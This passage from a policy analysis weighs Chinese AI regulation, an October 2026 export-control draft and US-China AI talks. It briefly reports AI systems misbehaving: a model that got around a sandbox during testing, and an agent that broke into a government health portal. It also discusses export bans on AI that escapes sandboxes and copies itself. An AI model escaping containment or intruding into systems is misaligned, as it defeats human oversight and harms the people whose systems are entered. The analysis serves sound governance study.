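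That is weaker support for the Party-first view than it looks. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means two words always occur together, stability scores 0.242, barely ahead of testing at 0.226 and "rights and interests" at 0.225. The word for stability, 稳定, also has an ordinary technical meaning. The 2023 Measures on generative AI require providers to offer "safe, stable and continuous" service, which is about keeping a website running. Regulators also issued their generative AI and labelling rules during these years, so a sample from the period will naturally mention content and labels often.

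The study is more useful for showing that neither "development" nor any term for weapons or loss of control ranks in the top five on any of its three scores. The absence of catastrophic-risk terms agrees with the table above, but the absence of "development" probably reflects the choice of texts, since a sample with more industrial plans would have given a different result.

Two other studies are weaker evidence for the order of priorities. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral dissertation in business management, coded documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese texts. This shows a preference for legislation but doesn't identify the risks it is meant to address. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) drew its government documents from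 a policy database and Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China, then added company documents and two proposals for an AI law. The sample suits the paper's aim of finding subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, but because it comes partly from a report on safety, it will contain more discussion of safety than Chinese AI policy as a whole.

### One chatbot, two failures

A hypothetical case shows the difference in treatment better than word counts do. Suppose a Chinese company wants to open a chatbot to the public. In one version, users can easily get it to call for the overthrow of the Communist Party. In the other, its political answers are faultless, but it gives a trained biologist real help with turning a virus into a weapon.

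| Stage | Banned political speech | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The company must test for it and register; the CAC can refuse | The company must register, but no rule requires a test for this |
| Rule after release | The 2023 Measures ban it by name | The Measures ban content that other laws forbid, and the Biosecurity Law forbids helping anyone to make such weapons |
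| Company's duty after release | Stop the output, remove it, correct the model, report it | The same |
| Sanction | Warning, order to correct, suspension, fines under the Cybersecurity Law | The same, with possible prosecution if the company acted knowingly |
| Who acts | Chiefly the CAC | The CAC, then probably the police, state security and health officials |

After release, Chinese law is against both failures. The Biosecurity Law's ban covers assistance "in any way", although a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as assistance by the company. The fines could also be the same. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases when a company fails to deal with prohibited content. Bans and penalties alone therefore show little difference between the two failures.

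Before release, the political version would very likely fail the required test, and the CAC could keep it off the market. The other version could pass with an excellent score, because the test doesn't have to include any questions about pathogens. A reviewer might choose to ask for a pathogen test anyway.

Who would notice a failure also matters. When a chatbot attacks the Party, screenshots spread, and the authorities are looking for them. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon has good reason to keep it secret, though the company might find the exchange if it searched its records for such requests.

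The remedy after release was also designed for speech. Deleting an offensive answer and retraining the model ends most of the harm, but a company can't take back harmful instructions that a user has already copied.

As Ng pointed out, officials could add the missing questions without a new law. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) leaves room for this because its list of 31 risks is in an appendix marked informative (资料性), which in a Chinese standard means reference material, not requirements. Officials could also act earlier, on the training data. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft standard on that data, notes that the drafters' idea of safety includes people's physical safety as well as censorship. On that basis, regulators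 could ask developers to exclude the most dangerous virology.

Some people in the industry think there is little time to add the questions. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong in November 2026 that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a threshold where it could do real harm. If he is right, the CAC will soon be registering chatbots that can help people do such harm, and it won't know which ones they are unless it adds the questions first.

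## What Beijing does when the goals conflict

In the autumn of 2026 Beijing faced three decisions in which growth, state security and protection from dangerous AI conflicted. It drafted limits on AI exports, responded to American calls to slow development of the most advanced models, and negotiated with Washington over AI accidents. Each of the four views of China's priorities implies something about what officials would do.

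| View | Export limits | Calls to slow down | Talks with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals support each other | Narrow limits that leave most trade open | More safeguards at the same speed | Cooperation on risk, with no limits on technology |
| Political security comes first | Limits on sensitive data and on tools that others could use against the state | Suspicion of foreign motives | A way to exchange warnings, but no foreign inspectors |
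| Catastrophic risk has a place | Limits based on what a model can do | Some interest in slowing down together | Procedures for a model that escapes control |
| Development comes first | Protection for valuable technology, easy terms for companies | Refusal | Talks that slow nobody down |

Most of these expectations are reconstructions after the event, so a match counts for less than a published forecast would.

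### The export-control draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft. The catalogue dates from 2001. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China can use its dominance of world production as leverage.

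A company can't send a banned technology abroad at all, but it can send a restricted one if it gets a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, divides the AI items into 6 bans and 17 restrictions. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Banned from export | Needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI that writes and mutates malicious code to avoid detection, above set thresholds | AI that helps to find software flaws |
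| Models | Models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive official class | Models trained on "important data", one class lower; the core technology of the largest or leading models |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, core government systems and critical infrastructure | Agents that plan, use tools or work together above set thresholds |
| Fake content | Accurate systems for verifying content in cross-border data | Other highly accurate detectors |
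| Hardware | – | Design of some AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerators |
| Language | – | Voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |

The core technology of a model includes its weights, source code and architecture. It needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its developer used at least 10^26 operations of computing to train it;
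- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure when the company exports it.

The parameter count matters most for now. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft does not name a ranking body, and the rankings that count include overall performance, number of users, training efficiency and safety, so a model could need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest in the world.

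That oddity suggests that the thresholds measure a model's value as well as its danger. Size and computing power are rough guides to a model's abilities, and so to its dangers. An American executive order of 2023 used the same figure of 10^26 for computing power. But popularity and efficiency make a model valuable without making it dangerous.

According to Colville, the ban on attack technology covers AI with high success rates at executing malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. But the draft limits the ban to technology that can harm the state by attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin lists no AI item about help with biological weapons. The biomedicine section does ban the export of gain-of-function techniques, which give a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. The drafters were evidently thinking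 about dangerous pathogens, but they covered only the laboratory methods and not the AI models that might explain them.

### Human control or valuable technology

In its published answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry cited both misuse and human control as reasons for the AI items. It warned that criminals or other non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code to attack sensitive systems, endangering China and humanity.

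The need for human control reasonably explains the ban on attack technology, but it explains little else. The draft also restricts the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and software that translates minority languages. Sharing either with foreign engineers wouldn't cause anyone to lose control of an AI system. The ministry justified the solar items by their uses in spaceflight and defence, not by the need for human control. In July, Xi objected to overstretching the concept of national security in AI, and other governments could now make the same complaint about this list.

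Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing had chosen "industries where China holds a growing edge". *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party-owned Global Times, also cites Chinese analysts who say such updates are necessary both for national security and to stop core technologies from flowing out. Xi linked the two motives in a 2020 speech, quoted by ChinaTalk, in which he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. An official who accepts that view can sincerely treat guarding a trade secret as security policy.

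The draft's licensing terms indicate what it protects. When a company releases restricted technology as open source, the ministry promises an automatic licence, which allows export almost as soon as the company reports it. A company that installs the same model on a foreign customer's own servers would ordinarily have to apply for a licence. Yet an open release also reaches the non-state actors the ministry worries about, while a company installing a model knows who its customer is.

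The provision makes more sense as industrial policy, in line with the state's support for open models, than as a safeguard against misuse or the loss of intellectual property. A ministry concerned mainly with either risk would have made the open release harder than the private deal. The goals conflict most directly in this part of the draft, which favours development.

Automatic licences cover only restricted technology, so a company couldn't use one to release a banned attack tool. Companies may let foreigners use restricted models through an app or online service without any licence. Distinguishing this kind of access from releasing the weights makes sense if the concern is misuse, because a company that keeps the weights can cut off a dangerous user.

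But the draft exempts technology that is already public, even from the bans. Kimi K3, which got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, would therefore be exempt even if its abilities met the thresholds. Banning its export would be pointless, since anyone can already download it. Still, as ChinaTalk points out, the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out their next large models before the rule is final, and a safety regulator would want to avoid that rush.

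Colville is less sure that the licences will stay easy to get. China has used automatic licences for goods, usually issuing them within ten working days, but it has no established procedure for technology. His example is DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, which DeepSeek published four days after the draft came out. DeepInfer might need a licence even though it isn't a model, because it speeds up one that was then first on a popular usage ranking. He concludes that the ministries mostly want to monitor releases, but that licensing would also let them delay or block releases later. The government could do that for safety reasons if it came to fear open models, but it could equally do it in a trade dispute.

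### What companies must do already

One part of the announcement took effect at once, on 16 October. Since then, any company has had to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, even if the export was already under way. ChinaTalk could find no precedent for the registration requirement in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. It also links the rule on foreign ownership to Beijing's decision to block the sale of Manus to the American firm Meta.

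The new procedure requires registration rather than approval, and so far seems to have caused little delay. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a claim by a social media account of the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The broadcaster had a motive to calm the industry, but if the claim is accurate, two leading developers completed the new procedure within a week.

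The comment period ended on 15 November. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a notice dated 1 December from the Korean law firm Yulchon, says the final scope has yet to be decided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal two days later. For now, companies must register, and the ministries could still drop or change the self-replication threshold.

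In Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences defends the draft as a framework that coordinates development with security. He is right that it includes both and that most AI technology would remain free to export. The official view therefore describes the draft as a whole fairly well, but it doesn't explain why open release received lenient terms.

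### The same capabilities inside China

The draft covers a model only when the technology moves out of China, which the Commerce Ministry calls the core of the matter. If a company in Hangzhou trained a model that can break out of sandboxes and copy itself, then sold it to a company in Beijing, the draft would require no testing, containment or reporting, because the model would not have left the country. As it stands, the draft would give people abroad more protection from such a model than people in China.

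This counts against the view that catastrophic risk has a firm place, but less than it first appears. The Commerce Ministry's power over the catalogue comes from foreign trade law, so it couldn't have regulated domestic models in this document. KSL reports that Washington also drew a line at nationality in June, when the American Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most powerful models on national security grounds, a restriction it later lifted. Governments often turn to export controls first because the legal powers already exist.

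The draft may affect domestic models indirectly. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list, so a developer that wants to publish a strong model will need some idea of how often it escapes a sandbox. Few developers want to build separate models for China and the rest of the world, so a ban on exporting an ability also gives them a reason not to build it. According to the headline of Ding and Anderson's November 2026 report, Chinese firms are scaling back cyber capabilities amid the proposed ban. If that continues, an export rule will have made domestic models somewhat safer, even though no one ordered developers to change them.

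A company that wants a dangerous ability for its own use, or for a government customer at home, has no such incentive. Closing that gap would require a domestic rule, which the NDRC could create by using the draft's measurements in the life-cycle standards it announced in November.

### American calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers at his company were also warning that AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

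The charge has some logic, because the American lead would last longer if every developer slowed down while American companies were ahead and American chip controls stayed in force. It makes less sense against American companies that slow down alone, because Chinese developers could then catch up. It also fits poorly with an article from that same weekend, dated 13 September, in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. If he is right about those models, China would benefit from slower American AI development.

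Global Times is close to the Party but usually more combative than China's diplomats, so its attack isn't the government's answer. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder. He called for prompt safeguards, but his reported remarks don't address the question of speed. In August Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's senior official for AI, had told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI.

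Chinese companies carried on as before. That same month, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, at least twice the size of its largest model at the time. China has not proposed anything like the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies, though The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

More safeguards with no slowdown is consistent with the official view. Under the development-first view, Beijing would have refused to slow down, but it didn't need to refuse because nobody with the power to slow American AI had made it an offer. Amodei runs only one company. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).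 Beijing's response is therefore very little evidence of whether it would accept a slowdown that applied to both countries.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

China Central Television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) traces the two governments' earlier talks on AI to a 2023 agreement between their leaders, which led to one official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

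The talks resumed in 2026 as part of trade negotiations, which is an unusual setting for them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the two countries held the dialogue there, alongside tariff cuts. Trade officials can be competent on AI, but they also handle the chips and export lists over which the two countries are fighting. A safety arrangement negotiated alongside tariffs can become something to bargain with.

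Xi and Trump then met in Washington in late September. They agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

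Accounts differ on whether the channel is already running. Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was. But on 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Bessent also said he expected the dialogue at the next summit, in Shenzhen, to let the two countries exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. That exchange would have been valuable, since Chinese rules don't yet require tests for catastrophic abilities. But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips.

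The public results of Shenzhen were thin:

- China's account promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.
- Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
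- Trump said they had agreed that at least some minimum limits would be good. Asked what these were, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, as 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports.
- Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

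The military understanding is the most substantial of these because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. It would also require China to give something up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has been trying to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. But the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

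The summit produced a promise to exchange warnings, but reports on it mention no agreed testing methods and no procedure for the incident channel. The promise partly supports the view that catastrophic risk has a place in the doctrine, though under that view one would also expect working procedures, which the reports do not yet show. The outcome also fits Henry Gao's reading of Chen's September article, that Beijing would cooperate on AI safety as long as it gave up no control over data or politics. It fits the development-first view just as well, since nothing agreed in Shenzhen slows a Chinese developer. Washington offered neither inspections nor a joint limit on capabilities, so the summit does not show whether Beijing would have refused them.

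A real incident would be a harder test, because Beijing would have to tell its main rival that a Chinese model had escaped control, and do so quickly enough to help. Beijing would first have to hear about the escape from the company responsible. Chinese state television reported that OpenAI took until August to notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal in June, and until 10 September to inform Australia. A Chinese company could be just as slow. The incident channel therefore depends partly on whether the disclosure duty that the NDRC has announced becomes a rule with penalties.

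### What three cases can settle

Among these cases, only the open-source licences show Beijing clearly choosing between development and security. Officials had to decide whether companies should face a serious obstacle before giving away the leading models, and they chose a quick procedure. The safety measures they did propose posed less of a threat to growth. Restricting exports of self-replicating malware would barely reduce most Chinese companies' earnings, and a channel for warnings costs almost nothing until someone has to use it. Beijing has shown that it will act on severe AI risks when doing so barely slows growth, but none of the cases shows what it would do if growth would suffer substantially.

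All three also concern foreigners, which skews the evidence, because trade, diplomacy and rivalry bring out any state's motive to protect its position. A decision on whether to let Chinese customers use a flagship model that failed a safety test would help more in deciding among the four views, but no such case is public. One may still have happened, since a regulator could have privately told a developer to wait, and neither would have had much reason to announce it.

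The evidence for a safety motive will be stronger if the ministries keep the ban on self-replication in the final catalogue after hearing from the companies. It would be stronger still if they also required a capability test before granting an automatic licence, since that would subject the open releases that Beijing has so far been keenest to protect to a safety check.
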